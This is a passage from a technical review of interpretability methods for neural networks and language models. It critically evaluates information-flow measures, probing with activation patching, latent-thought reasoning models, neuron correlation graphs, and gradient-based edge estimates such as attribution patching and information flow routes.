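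Flow was more useful for choosing groups of edges or neurons. Venkatesh and colleagues gradually weakened those with the highest ratio of attribute flow to label flow. On the synthetic data, bias fell by almost 10 percentage points while accuracy fell by 2 points. When they chose targets by the opposite ratio, bias rose and accuracy fell. On the census data, random choices gave results between those of the two ratios. On the digits, flow hardly predicted the effect of any single edge, but the trade-off followed the same trend with more deletions.

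Some of the success with single edges may be due to the size of their weights rather than the information they carry. An edge's flow includes its weight, and deleting a large weight tends to have a large effect whatever the neuron encodes. Edges that leave the same neuron differ in flow only because of their weights. Venkatesh and colleagues do not report how well the weights alone would have predicted the effects. The results for whole neurons are better evidence, because that ranking used no weights, and weakening neurons generally worked better than weakening edges.

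A further complication in the census results is that the team selected the data so that two-thirds of the men and one-third of the women had high incomes. Income alone therefore provides about 0.08 bits of information about sex, and a neuron that encoded only income would still show some flow about sex. The 2020 paper had warned that the flows of two dependent messages are hard to tell apart.

### The unused neuron and the gate

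Venkatesh and colleagues also give two counterexamples in which flow does not predict the effect of an intervention at all. In one, a neuron is strongly correlated with the protected attribute, but all its outgoing weights are zero. Its flow can be arbitrarily large, yet deleting the neuron has no effect. Multiplying by the weights solves this case, because every outgoing edge then has a flow of zero. It would not help if the neuron passed the information to another neuron whose outgoing weights were zero.

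In the other counterexample, a neuron carries no information about M but controls whether M gets through. Suppose M is 0 or 1, W is independently 0 or −2, all with equal probability, and the output is

M + W if that is positive, and 0 otherwise

When W is 0 the output equals M, and when W is −2 the output is always 0. W has no flow about M under any conditioning, because another edge already carries all of M and W adds nothing to it. The output contains 0.31 bits about M, and deleting W raises this to 1 bit, so W strongly affects how the output depends on M despite having no flow about it. Someone trying to remove bias by looking for flow about sex would miss a gate like this.

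Venkatesh and colleagues answer the question in their title "in the affirmative". That is a fair answer to whether information flow can "suggest" where to intervene, at least in networks with a few neurons per layer. They propose using flow to narrow down the places worth stimulating in a brain and then confirming them by experiment, and the trade-off results support that use. The correlations are too low for flow to replace the experiments. The test also measured only effects on the output, so it provides no evidence about which neurons influence which others. And a language model has much more room for information it doesn't need than a hidden layer of three neurons does.

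### A belief that is readable before it matters

In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) found such information in a language model. They gave language models sequences from hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between hidden states and emit a symbol at each step, with probabilities that depend on the current state. Many language models learn from the sequence, without extra training, to predict the next symbol almost as well as possible. The ideal predictor tracks a belief, which is the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far.

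Dai and colleagues looked for this belief in Qwen-3-1.7B, which has 28 layers. For each of 75 processes, they generated 4,096 sequences, fitted probes on 80% of them and tested the probes on the rest. Each probe reduced the residual stream to the directions in which it varied most, usually eight, and predicted the belief from those by linear regression.

To test whether the model used the belief, they took 1,024 pairs of sequences whose most likely states differed. They ran the model on one sequence, patched in activations from the other at one layer and one position, and counted how often the model's top prediction became the one implied by the other sequence's belief. One version of the patch replaced the whole residual vector, another replaced only its components along the eight directions, and the narrowest made the smallest change that would alter the probe's reading.

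All three patches worked in later layers. But when the hidden state changed slowly and the symbols were noisy, a good prediction required many past symbols. In that setting, even replacing the whole vector in layers 0 to 2 did not change the prediction, although the probe decoded the belief accurately from those layers. Someone mapping the network with probes would have placed the belief there and assumed that later layers read it from there.

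A probe can succeed this early because the belief depends mainly on recent symbols, and a single attention layer can collect those. When Dai and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on one such process, its attention fell mostly on the last six symbols, and a linear function of the recent symbols closely matched its output. The probe on Qwen may therefore be computing the belief itself, from symbols the early layers have collected, before the model has computed it.

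The failed patch is weaker evidence that the early information goes unused. It changed only one position, so later layers could still read the original symbols from all the others and rebuild the original belief. Dai and colleagues also patched only the positions before the current one. Replacing one had little effect, but when the symbols were noisy, replacing four to six often transferred the other sequence's belief, especially in later layers. The information is spread over several positions, so when one is patched the others can compensate, as backup heads do in GPT-2.

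Successful patches in late layers also need careful interpretation. Dai and colleagues found that the residual stream there is already close to the form of an output, so replacing the whole vector mostly inserts a finished prediction. Even the narrowest patch may do this, because the ideal prediction for a known process is a linear function of the belief. Changing the direction that encodes the belief can therefore change the prediction directly.

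A bigram predictor uses only the latest symbol. The probe could read its predictions accurately from the model for both slow, noisy processes and fast, clear ones. Patching these predictions had essentially no effect for the slow, noisy processes, but it worked almost as well as patching the belief for the fast, clear ones, where the latest symbol nearly identifies the hidden state. A probe's accuracy therefore does not show whether the information it reads matters in a given setting.

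Dai and colleagues report another case of readable but unused information in OLMo-2-1B, where the probe decoded the belief well but every kind of patch failed. A simpler explanation is that the model's predictions didn't follow the belief even without patching, since OLMo models were the worst at this task. Replacing the whole vector after the last layer makes the model give exactly the prediction it would have given on the other sequence, so this patch can fail only if that prediction doesn't match the belief. The patches confirm that the belief did not determine the model's predictions, but they don't show where the information was lost.

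### Reasoning patterns that also appear in the controls

Some language models reason without writing out their steps. Before answering, they feed a hidden state back in as the next input several times. Researchers call these states latent thoughts. In one such model, Coconut, the latent thoughts seemed to represent several paths through a graph at once and gradually narrow to the right one, like a breadth-first search. In another, CODI, researchers could decode the intermediate results of arithmetic problems from its latent thoughts.

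In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) tested whether these patterns explain the answers. They trained separate versions of GPT-2 small with six latent thoughts to follow links through a graph of concepts and to solve GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. As one control, they trained a "pause" model on Coconut's curriculum but replaced the recycled states with fixed learned tokens, so no thought could feed into the next. Another control kept Coconut's recycling but changed the order of its training stages.

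Like Coconut, the pause model showed a search pattern in which the probability of the correct concepts grew. Coconut trained with the disturbed curriculum showed the reverse, although it still recycled its states. The pattern therefore depends on the curriculum and does not require the recycling that was supposed to produce it. In arithmetic, intermediate results could be decoded more often overall from the pause model than from CODI, yet the pause model solved 26.4% of the problems and CODI 41.8%.

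Aswal and colleagues then removed the thoughts when testing the trained models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with and without them.

| Model | Graph, with thoughts | Graph, without | Arithmetic, with thoughts | Arithmetic, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause tokens | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Coconut, disturbed curriculum | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
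| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |

On the graph task, Coconut did as well without the thoughts that seemed to contain its search. But the model may use those thoughts when they are present and have a backup for when they are missing. Aswal and colleagues therefore also ran each model on a prompt with a different answer and restored the thoughts from the original prompt. On the graph task, this recovered almost none of the original output, while restoring the prompt positions recovered most of it. The models seem to get the answer directly from the prompt.

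In arithmetic, the thoughts clearly affect the answers. Removing them lowered Coconut's accuracy by 28 points, and in three of the four models, restoring all of them together recovered more of the original output than restoring any other part. One of those three, the Coconut model with the disturbed curriculum, did better with its thoughts removed. Its thoughts apparently made its answers worse on average, so a strong causal effect is not evidence of useful reasoning either.

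Aswal and colleagues argue that influence is a matter of degree, and that even the thoughts in the graph task have some. They identified the directions within each thought to which the model's error was most sensitive. Removing these directions left accuracy on the graph task unchanged. Amplifying them, by up to 100 times, changed the answers of Coconut and the pause model more often than amplifying random directions did. They acknowledge that a thought amplified that far may be unlike anything the model normally produces. Like a patch that activates a dormant path, the amplification shows that these models can respond to their thoughts, but the removal result suggests that they normally do not need to on this task.

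## Correlation graphs of neurons and attention heads in language models

A probe reads information from one part of a model at a time, but several research groups have studied how the parts vary together, using methods neuroscientists developed for brain scans. A scanner records a signal from each brain region every second or two. To map functional connectivity, neuroscientists correlate every pair of signals over time, keep the strongest correlations and study the shape of the resulting graph. Researchers do the same with a language model by running it on a text, treating each token as a moment in time and correlating the activations of its units.

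Correlation graphs can predict how well a model handles a text, and switching off their most connected units can severely impair the model. Neither result shows that influence passes along the edges, and in one of the main kinds of graph it cannot.

### Borrowing from brain scans

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Functional Network*, drew correlation graphs for small image classifiers, computing the correlations across images instead of moments in time. The graphs were more tightly clustered than random ones, as brain graphs are, but the researchers did not test them by switching off any units.

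*Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) applied independent component analysis to the MLP outputs of three language models. In brain scans, this method identifies overlapping groups of regions that are active together. Masking certain groups, typically less than 2% of the units, significantly impaired a model. Keeping less than 10% of the units was enough to match the original performance.

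To see whether the same groups recur, Liu and colleagues derived ten template groups from 100 texts, then ten groups from each of 100 further texts. They counted two groups as a match when more than a fifth of the units in either group were in both. Across four kinds of text, the matches total 2,716 in GPT-2, 648 in Qwen2.5-3B and 19 in ChatGLM3-6B. They suggest that larger models divide processing more finely than ten groups can capture, but the counts would look the same if larger models had fewer recurring groups.

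### Predicting perplexity from a graph

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) did the most extensive work of this kind in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, using a method they call graph probing. They ran about 10,000 texts of 256 to 1,024 tokens through each model and, for each text, computed the Pearson correlation between every pair of units in one layer. They trained a probe to predict the model's perplexity on the text from these correlations. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

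The table gives the share of the variation in perplexity (R²) that the probes explained on held-out texts. Each pair of values is for a linear probe and a small neural network.

| Model | From activations | From correlations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.40, 0.39 | 0.85, 0.91 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.42, 0.43 | 0.86, 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.42, 0.40 | 0.86, 0.91 |

Removing the weakest 90% of the edges hardly changed the results, and R² was still above 0.6 with only the strongest 1% left. The method also worked on models with up to 14 billion parameters, and the middle layers gave the best predictions.

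Zheng and colleagues conclude that the graph contains much richer information than the activations. This cannot be literally true, because they computed the graph from the activations, so a probe on the full activations could in principle do at least as well. The comparison depends on how each method summarises a text. In a related test, where the probes predicted the dates of artworks and the locations of places, the activation probe received only each unit's average over the text. For GPT-2 that is 768 numbers, whereas the graph has 294,528 distinct pairs. Averaging also discards the variation from token to token, which is what a correlation measures.

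Part of the success could come from something as simple as the length of the text. Suppose two unrelated units each vary with variance 1, but both jump to 100 on the first token. Over a text of t tokens, their correlation is about

10,000 / (10,000 + t)

which is 0.98 for 256 tokens and 0.91 for 1,024. The probe could therefore read the length of the text from this one edge. Longer texts tend to have lower perplexity, because the model has more context for the later tokens. Researchers have found spikes of this kind in many language models. A probe trained on text length alone would show how much of the prediction it explains.

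Even perfect prediction from the correlations would not show that the model uses them. The information may be readable but unused, as when a probe can decode a belief before that belief affects the model's output. The text is a common cause, since it determines both the activations and how hard the next token is to predict.

### Switching off the hubs

Zheng and colleagues therefore also intervened. They first looked for hubs, the units with the most or strongest connections. In two Qwen2.5 models, nearly 40 of the top 50 hubs in the average graph were also hubs in the graphs of all the individual texts.

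They then set 1% of the units in a middle layer to zero at every token and tested the models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Disabling random units lowered accuracy by less than 1%, and disabling the units with the highest activations lowered it by at least 20%. Disabling the top hubs lowered it by 45.4% in the model with 0.5 billion parameters, 57.5% at 1.5 billion, 61.6% at 3 billion, 66.6% at 7 billion and 69.8% at 14 billion.

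These figures are probably relative to each model's original score. A model that starts at 80% and loses 69.8% of that ends at 24%, about what guessing among four options would give. If all five models fell to chance, the percentages rise only because the larger models started with higher scores.

The experiment is good evidence that the hubs matter, and the comparison with the most active units makes it less likely that they matter only because their values are large. Zheng and colleagues also take the experiment as causal evidence that language models use their "topological structure", meaning the graph, but it does not test any of the graph's edges. Testing an edge requires changing one unit and measuring another, whereas the experiment changes units and measures the model's answers.

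The result of that test is known in advance for these graphs. The "neurons" are the entries of the residual stream at one layer, 896 in the smallest Qwen model. As with concepts extracted from a single layer, overwriting one entry leaves the other 895 unchanged at every token, so the true effect along each of the graph's roughly 400,000 possible edges is zero. Two entries correlate because earlier layers wrote to both in response to the same text.

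A unit can thus be a hub without sending anything to its neighbours, and disabling it can severely damage the model for reasons unrelated to those neighbours. Every later component reads from the residual stream, so an entry with an unusual value may affect all of them. Setting the entry to zero can also give it a value it never takes in normal use. Replacing the hubs with their average values would test that explanation, as would disabling other units with equally large and variable activations but fewer connections.

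The entries may also be poor units for a map. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) measured how widely the effects of an ablation spread over the possible next tokens. Ablating one entry of the residual stream scored about 60%, close to the 64% expected for a random vector, while ablating a sparse autoencoder feature scored 10–14%. A single entry therefore seems to have no specific function that an edge could describe.

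In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues removed the *least* connected units from one layer of the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Accuracy fell by 2.86% when they removed a tenth of the units and by 11.73% when they removed a quarter. With a quarter removed, the model's accuracy was still over 51%, compared with 30% under WANDA, an established pruning method. But WANDA was designed to remove individual weights rather than whole units. The result supports using connectedness to decide which units to remove, but it also concerns nodes.

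### Small-world graphs of attention heads

A graph that joins components in different layers could at least contain real paths of influence. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) built such a graph from attention heads in *Looking Inside LLMs*. They drew on a finding that people with higher intelligence test scores tend to have brain graphs with a stronger "small-world" structure. In a small-world graph, a node's neighbours tend to be joined to each other, yet any two nodes are only a few steps apart.

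They gave each model 400 abstract reasoning questions from a benchmark called DRE-Bench. For each head, they recorded the query vector, which determines where the head looks, and averaged it over the tokens of the model's answer. This gave one vector per head and question. To compare two heads, they used canonical correlation analysis. It finds the weighted combination of each head's entries that correlate best across the questions, then the next best pair, and so on. With ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on for these correlations, the similarity is

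artanh(ρ₁) + artanh(ρ₂) + …

The function artanh gives extra weight to strong correlations, so a correlation of 0.5 adds 0.55 and one of 0.9 adds 1.47. They joined the most similar 25% of pairs and computed

small-world index = (C / C random) × (E / E random)

C, the average clustering, is the share of a node's pairs of neighbours that are joined to each other, averaged over all nodes. E, the efficiency, is the average of 1/distance over all pairs of nodes. The random values come from shuffled graphs in which every node keeps its number of edges.

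At both difficulty levels tested, the six models ranked in the same order by index as by the probability they gave the correct answers. The same was true of seven training checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B. On the harder questions, the model's average error per answer token fell from 0.83 to 0.37 during training, while the index rose from 0.46 to 1.19. The table shows the six models' results on the easier questions, and the index after the researchers removed half of each model's weights with SparseGPT, a standard method.

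| Model | Error per answer token | Index | Index after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.082 | 1.82 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.095 | 1.59 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.098 | 1.38 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.114 | 1.22 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.138 | 1.19 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.169 | 0.92 | 0.51 |

Ranking the intact models by size gives the same order, so size would predict their performance as well as the index does. Comparing checkpoints of one model avoids this problem, but anything that rises steadily during training will track performance. The pruned models are more informative because pruning disturbs the link with size. After pruning, Llama-3.2-3B has the highest index of all, yet it scored 45.5% on a set of standard tasks, while Qwen3-14B scored 57.1%. This result counts against reading the index as a general measure of ability, although the tasks differ from the reasoning questions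 in the original comparison.

The construction of the graph also limits what the index can show. With 25% of the pairs joined and every other pair at least two steps apart, the efficiency cannot exceed 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625. A random graph this dense usually comes close to that limit, so an index well above 1 must come almost entirely from clustering. The similarity score can also be high for unrelated heads. If each head's queries vary in 100 directions, two unrelated heads would have a top correlation of about 0.87 over 400 questions, because there are so many combinations of directions to choose from. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends on the number of directions as well as how strongly the heads are related.

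Their only intervention was pruning. They noticed that important heads tend to have their connections concentrated within one cluster, so they devised a pruning method that removes fewer weights from such heads and from the layers containing them. It worked better than the alternatives they tried. With 70% of the weights removed from Llama-3.2-3B, perplexity was about 50, compared with 71 for SparseGPT alone. The method also kept the index higher.

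That is evidence that the graph helps decide where to prune. But much of the benefit came from choosing between whole layers, including their MLPs, which are not in the graph. On Qwen3-8B with 70% of the weights removed, the full method gave a perplexity of 20.1. Using only the layer scores raised perplexity by 10.2, and using only the head scores raised it by 20.0. The experiment also does not show that small-world structure improves reasoning, because a gentler way of pruning would preserve both the index and the performance even if neither affected the other.

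An edge between heads in different layers might be causal, but the similarity score cannot show whether it is. The score has no direction, and two heads that respond to the same features of a question will score highly even if neither affects the other. A short path through the graph is therefore a chain of similar heads, which gives no reason to think that information flows along it.

### Sparse features that fire together

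Sparse autoencoder features are easier to interpret than single entries of the residual stream. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) linked features in adjacent layers of Gemma 2 2B if their activations correlated above 0.9 over the tokens of a single prompt. They discarded features that fire on more than 1% of ordinary text and split the rest into connected groups.

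Prompts about the capital of China gave one group of features for China and another for capital cities. The groups were tested by setting the features in one to zero and amplifying those in another. With the China features off and the Nigeria features on, the model answered a question about China's language with "English". Swaps between countries succeeded 96% of the time, swaps between kinds of fact 93%, and both at once 90%. Using only the most influential feature for each concept or relation lowered these rates to 83%, 83% and 75%. The method worked much less well for transforming verbs, for example into the past tense, where the three rates were 48%, 23% and 19%.

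These interventions test the groups more directly than the hub experiment tested its graph, because they produce a specific predicted answer instead of general damage. They also used prompts worded differently from those that produced the graph. But correlation alone did not identify the groups that matter. Most groups had little effect when ablated, and the researchers chose, partly by hand, the two or three that did.

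The edges remain untested and have a simpler explanation. If two features fire only on the same single token of a prompt, their correlation is exactly 1, even if they are otherwise unrelated. A threshold of 0.9 therefore tends to group features that respond to the same word. Features in adjacent layers may also correlate because the residual stream carries the same content forward and each layer's autoencoder encodes it separately. Ablating one feature and checking whether its neighbour in the next layer changes would show which edges are more than correlations.

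A feature's importance in a graph may also depend partly on the autoencoder or transcoder used to define it. When Deng and colleagues repeated the translation task with transcoders, which learn to imitate an MLP's computation instead of reconstructing activations, about 27% of swaps succeeded, compared with 64–98% for the sparse autoencoder. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, found a similar problem with features that respond to a single word. Ablating one usually made the model less likely to predict that word. But with one family of autoencoders, the word returned to near its original rank in 96–98% of cases, while features from two other families were harder to replace. They suspect this is due to differences in how the autoencoders were trained.

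### Co-activation compared with shuffled groups

*Sparse Feature Coactivation* used ablation to help select the groups, so its results do not show how often co-activation alone would find a useful group. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) provide a better test in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They looked for groups of MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that repeatedly rank among the top five in their layers on the same prompts, then tested the groups by ablating them on new prompts.

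A group had to pass three tests in at least one layer. First, removing the group had to change the prediction substantially. Second, removing all the layer's MLP neurons except a few that rank among the most important on more than a fifth of all prompts also had to change the prediction. Third, keeping only the group and those few neurons had to leave the prediction almost intact.

The results depended on how the researchers ranked the neurons. Ranking by activation alone produced groups that passed on 2.5–2.7% of about 850,000 prompts. Multiplying each activation by an estimate of how strongly the prediction depends on it raised this to 9.9%. As a control, the researchers shuffled neurons between the second method's successful groups, keeping each neuron in its original layer. The shuffled groups passed on 2.9% of prompts, slightly more than with activation alone.

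This control is demanding because the shuffled groups still consist of neurons that the better method picked out as important. The comparison suggests that neurons with high activations are often not the ones that matter, even when they are active together. It covers only one model and one way of forming groups, so it does not rule out better methods based on activity alone.

Even when a group passes all three tests, how its neurons influence one another remains unknown. One group of six neurons in six layers makes the model choose a word beginning with a vowel after "an". With the other ordinary MLP neurons in those layers turned off, the divergence from the original prediction was 0.06 with all six present, between 0.06 and 0.07 with any one removed, and 4.56 with all six removed. Shilov and colleagues describe this as redundant voting, in which several neurons push the prediction the same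 way and can replace each other. The neurons belong together because they contribute to the same result, and they need not influence one another. In another group, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

### What the graphs are useful for

Correlation graphs can be useful for prediction even if they are not causal. Predicting perplexity has little use, since anyone who can record the activations can compute it directly from the model's output. Detecting false statements would be more valuable. Zheng and colleagues gave three small models questions followed by true or false answers, and trained probes to tell the true answers from the false ones. Probes trained on the correlation graph were up to 9.73% more accurate than probes trained on activations. Zheng and colleagues call this hallucination detection, but the models were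 reading answers that somebody else had written. A test on false statements that the models generated themselves would be closer to how a detector would be used in practice.

A graph might also serve as a diagnostic, for example to flag changes in a model's internal patterns after further training. It would only have to flag them reliably, and users could investigate the cause by other means.

The evidence so far supports using correlation graphs to choose which nodes to test. Researchers used a list of hubs to find a few units whose removal was disastrous, and groups of sparse features to find successful swaps. It is still unclear whether correlation is also a good guide to edges, because none of these experiments changed one unit and measured its neighbour. An experimenter could test this by using path patching on the most strongly correlated pairs of heads in different layers and on a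 random sample of other pairs. The difference in how often the two sets show an effect would measure how much the graph helps. Redundancy would hide some real edges in both sets, so the experimenter would also need to patch some heads in groups.

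## Estimating edges from weights and gradients without intervening

Correlation graphs use only recorded activations, but a researcher with a copy of a language model also has its weights. The weights specify how each activation depends on the ones before it, so the researcher can calculate the effect of a change from ordinary runs, without making the change. The calculation is usually approximate, because an exact one would amount to rerunning the model with the change in place. Neuroscientists can't do this, because they don't know a brain's exact equations.

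### A straight-line estimate of a patch

Let M be a measure of the output, such as the logit difference, and let *a* be one activation. The gradient of M with respect to *a* is the rate at which M changes when *a* changes very slightly. If that rate stayed the same over a larger change, then

estimated change in M = (new value of *a* − old value of *a*) × gradient at the old value

For example, if the gradient is 2 and *a* moves from 0.5 to 0.8, the estimate is 0.6. Researchers call this method attribution patching. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) describes it as a first-order approximation to activation patching.

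Attribution patching is appealing because it takes less computation than exact patching, which needs a separate forward pass for each component. Attribution patching needs only two forward passes, one for each prompt, and one backward pass, which training uses to work out how to adjust the weights. That single backward pass gives the gradient for every activation.

The same idea works for edges. A component's input is the sum of earlier components' outputs, so the estimate for the edge from A to B is the change in A's output multiplied by the gradient of M with respect to B's input. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) counts over 79,000 edges in Gemma 2 2B when each attention head has separate nodes for its query, key, value and output. Patching each edge separately would take over 79,000 runs for each pair of prompts, while estimating them all still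 takes three passes.

In Pearl's terms, a gradient is the effect of a vanishingly small intervention, which anyone with the network's equations can compute. This makes it different from an observational statistic such as transfer entropy. When Y copies an alternating X, the transfer entropy is zero, but the gradient of Y with respect to X is 1. However, an edge estimated from a gradient has not passed an intervention test, because a patch changes an activation substantially and nobody has checked that the model responds in proportion.

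The choice of new value matters as much as it does in real patching. An activation that never varies may have a large gradient, but an estimate based on two prompts multiplies that gradient by the difference between the activation's values on those prompts, which is zero. To detect the activation's influence, the researcher has to estimate the effect of setting it to some other value, such as zero.

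### Where the straight line fails

Let ReLU(x) be x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, and suppose

M = 1 − ReLU(1 − *a*)

M equals *a* from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 as *a* increases. Moving *a* from 2 to 0 lowers M by 1, but the gradient at *a* = 2 is 0, so multiplying the gradient by the change in *a* gives an estimate of 0 × −2 = 0. Moving *a* from 0 to 2 raises M by 1, but the gradient at *a* = 0 is 1, so the estimate is 1 × 2 = 2.

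Attention has flat regions too. If a head gives one token an attention weight of 0.99, the gradient of that weight with respect to the token's score is 0.99 × 0.01 ≈ 0.01. Lowering the score by 6 would cut the weight to about 0.20, but a linear estimate from the gradient gives a drop of only about 0.06.

Integrated gradients corrects this by averaging the gradient over many points between the old value and the new one. As *a* moves from 2 to 0, the gradient is 0 for the first half of the path and 1 for the second. The average is 0.5, which gives the correct change of −2 × 0.5 = −1. When only one activation changes, the average always gives the exact answer, because the total change equals the distance multiplied by the average slope.

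Averaging gradients along a separate path for each activation would require many of the extra runs that the gradient method is meant to avoid. Researchers therefore usually move many activations together, for example by shifting the whole input gradually from one prompt to the other. Each estimate is then a share of the joint effect, which can differ from the effect of patching one part alone. The AND and OR gates from activation patching illustrate this when written as AB and A + B − AB, with both inputs moving from 1 to 0.

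| Gate | Real effect of changing A alone | Estimate from one gradient | Estimate from the average gradient, moving A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A OR B | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| A AND B | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |

Here the single gradient gives exactly the same results as the patch, so it also misses both inputs of the OR gate. The averaged gradient detects both inputs of both gates, and its two estimates for each gate add up to the true joint effect of −1. But it gives the two gates identical scores, so it cannot show whether one input could replace the other.

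### How well gradients match real patches

Averaging seems to help in practice. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that a method that averages gradients between two inputs has the best average performance on MIB, a benchmark for circuit discovery. They also cite evidence that gradient scores vary widely from one input to another. This benchmark result concerns whole circuits, which can work well even if some of their edge estimates are poor.

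Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, compared gradients with full-size patches more directly. They looked for sparse autoencoder features that make Pythia-70M continue "the men in the park" with "are" instead of "is". They used gradients only to choose candidates. To be a candidate, a feature had to take clearly different values in singular and plural sentences and have a gradient among the 100 highest or lowest at its position in the prompt.

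They then tested each candidate feature by patching in the value it had in a matching sentence with the other grammatical number, and kept the feature if this closed more than a fifth of the gap in the model's preference for singular verbs. An edge between two features had to pass the same test, with the later feature's value as the outcome. In one case, giving a plural-noun feature its singular value moved a verb-selecting feature at the last word an average of 75% of the way to its own singular value. They removed a direct edge if its effect became too small once they held the features in between at their normal values. The edges on their map have therefore passed an intervention, but a true edge may be missing if the screen rejected one of its features.

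The screen rejected some important features. In simple sentences, the gradients picked out three features that mark plural nouns. In sentences where the noun was inside a clause, they picked out only one, although full-size patches showed that the other two also had strong effects there. The screen also missed important features in the token embeddings of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Solinsky and Pakhomov found these by patching all 16,384 features in Gemma and all 32,768 in Llama. The same exhaustive search of Pythia's embeddings found nothing new, so the screen worked worse in the larger models, where patching every feature takes more compute.

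A successful patch could also mislead them. When they set one feature at the end of phrases like "the man that the dog sees", it strongly promoted plural verbs. As with a patch through a dormant path, they found the mistake by recording ordinary values. The feature follows the number of the nearer noun, "dog", while the next verb has to agree with "man". The model can respond to this feature but does not use it for the agreement they were studying.

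### From attention weights to information flow routes

Attention weights are unreliable as edges between tokens because, after a few layers, each position holds a mixture of many tokens. A large weight on a position therefore does not mean that the token originally there matters. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed two ways to trace the weights back to the input tokens. Both methods average the heads in each layer and give half the total weight to what each position already holds in the residual stream.

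Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights along each path and adds up the products. Attention flow treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and computes the largest possible flow from end to end. A path with weights of 0.5 and 0.4 contributes 0.2 in rollout but can carry up to 0.4 in flow.

They tested both on a six-layer transformer trained to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token and measured the effect on the prediction. The table shows the average rank correlation between these effects and the attention scores.

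| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Attention rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Attention flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Raw attention in the middle layers had almost no relation to which words mattered. The corrections, rollout and flow, helped much less in DistilBERT, a pretrained model, on a sentiment task. There, raw attention, rollout and flow all had average correlations of at most 0.14 with the gradients of the input words. Rollout and flow use only the attention weights, so they leave out what each head copies and everything the MLPs do.

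Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, avoid raw attention for the same reason. They train transformers to forecast several time series and use gradient-based scores to infer which series drives which. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a past value directly affects a series exactly when a squared gradient, averaged over the data, is above zero. Averaging helps with flat regions, since the average for the ReLU example is positive if *a* is below 1 on some inputs. But these edges describe relationships in the data, not inside the transformer. The proof does not apply to the transformer's activations, because it assumes that each series has its own independent noise, which activations lack.

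Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, trace edges inside the network using what the heads and MLPs add to the residual stream as well as the attention weights. They start from the final vector at the last token and work backwards, keeping each contribution whose importance exceeds a threshold. A contribution is important if it is close to the sum it helps to form:

proximity = size of the sum − distance between the contribution and the sum

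Negative values count as zero, and a contribution's importance is its share of the total proximity. If two components add 5 and 3 to make 8, their proximities are 5 and 3, so their importances are 5/8 and 3/8.

This measure can differ greatly from the effect of an intervention. Suppose three components add 10, −10 and 1. The sum is 1, so the measure assigns all the importance to the third component and none to the others. Deleting the second would raise the sum from 1 to 11. The method also holds the attention weights fixed, so it counts what a head adds to the residual stream but not the head's effect on where later heads attend. In GPT-2's indirect-object circuit, the S-inhibition heads mainly affect where the name mover heads attend.

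Even so, most of the heads in the routes for that task are ones that patching had found. The routes also include several heads that are active on every prompt. These heads drop out when Ferrando and Voita subtract the results for sentences with three different names, which suggests that they serve a general function. *The Same But Different* (2024), a study of multilingual models, used both methods and found the results mostly consistent, though information flow routes tended to produce larger circuits with more generic components.

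The two methods disagreed more on a task in which GPT-2 small must complete an end year that is later than the starting year. Earlier researchers had patched in activations from prompts where the starting year ended in 01. Ferrando and Voita found that the same heads were important for those prompts as for the originals, and argue that patching is fragile because its results depend on the contrasting prompt. Another explanation is that the heads are active in both cases but pass on different numbers, which patching can detect but a count of active heads cannot.

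The routes take much less compute to find. For 50 examples of the indirect-object task, Ferrando and Voita's method took 5 seconds on one GPU, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC.

### Tracing why a head looks where it does

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces the influence that information flow routes leave out. Its method, ACC++, explains why a head attends from one token to another. The attention score for a pair of tokens depends on both tokens' vectors and a matrix that combines the head's query and key weights. A standard decomposition splits this matrix into pairs of directions, and each pair relates a component of the current token's vector to a component of the vector of the token the head attends to.

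ACC++ also splits each token's vector into the outputs of earlier components. A candidate signal is one component's output along one direction. The method ranks the candidates by integrated gradients, then removes them from the calculation one at a time, recomputing the attention weight after each removal, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges, and the method repeats the process for the heads that produced them.

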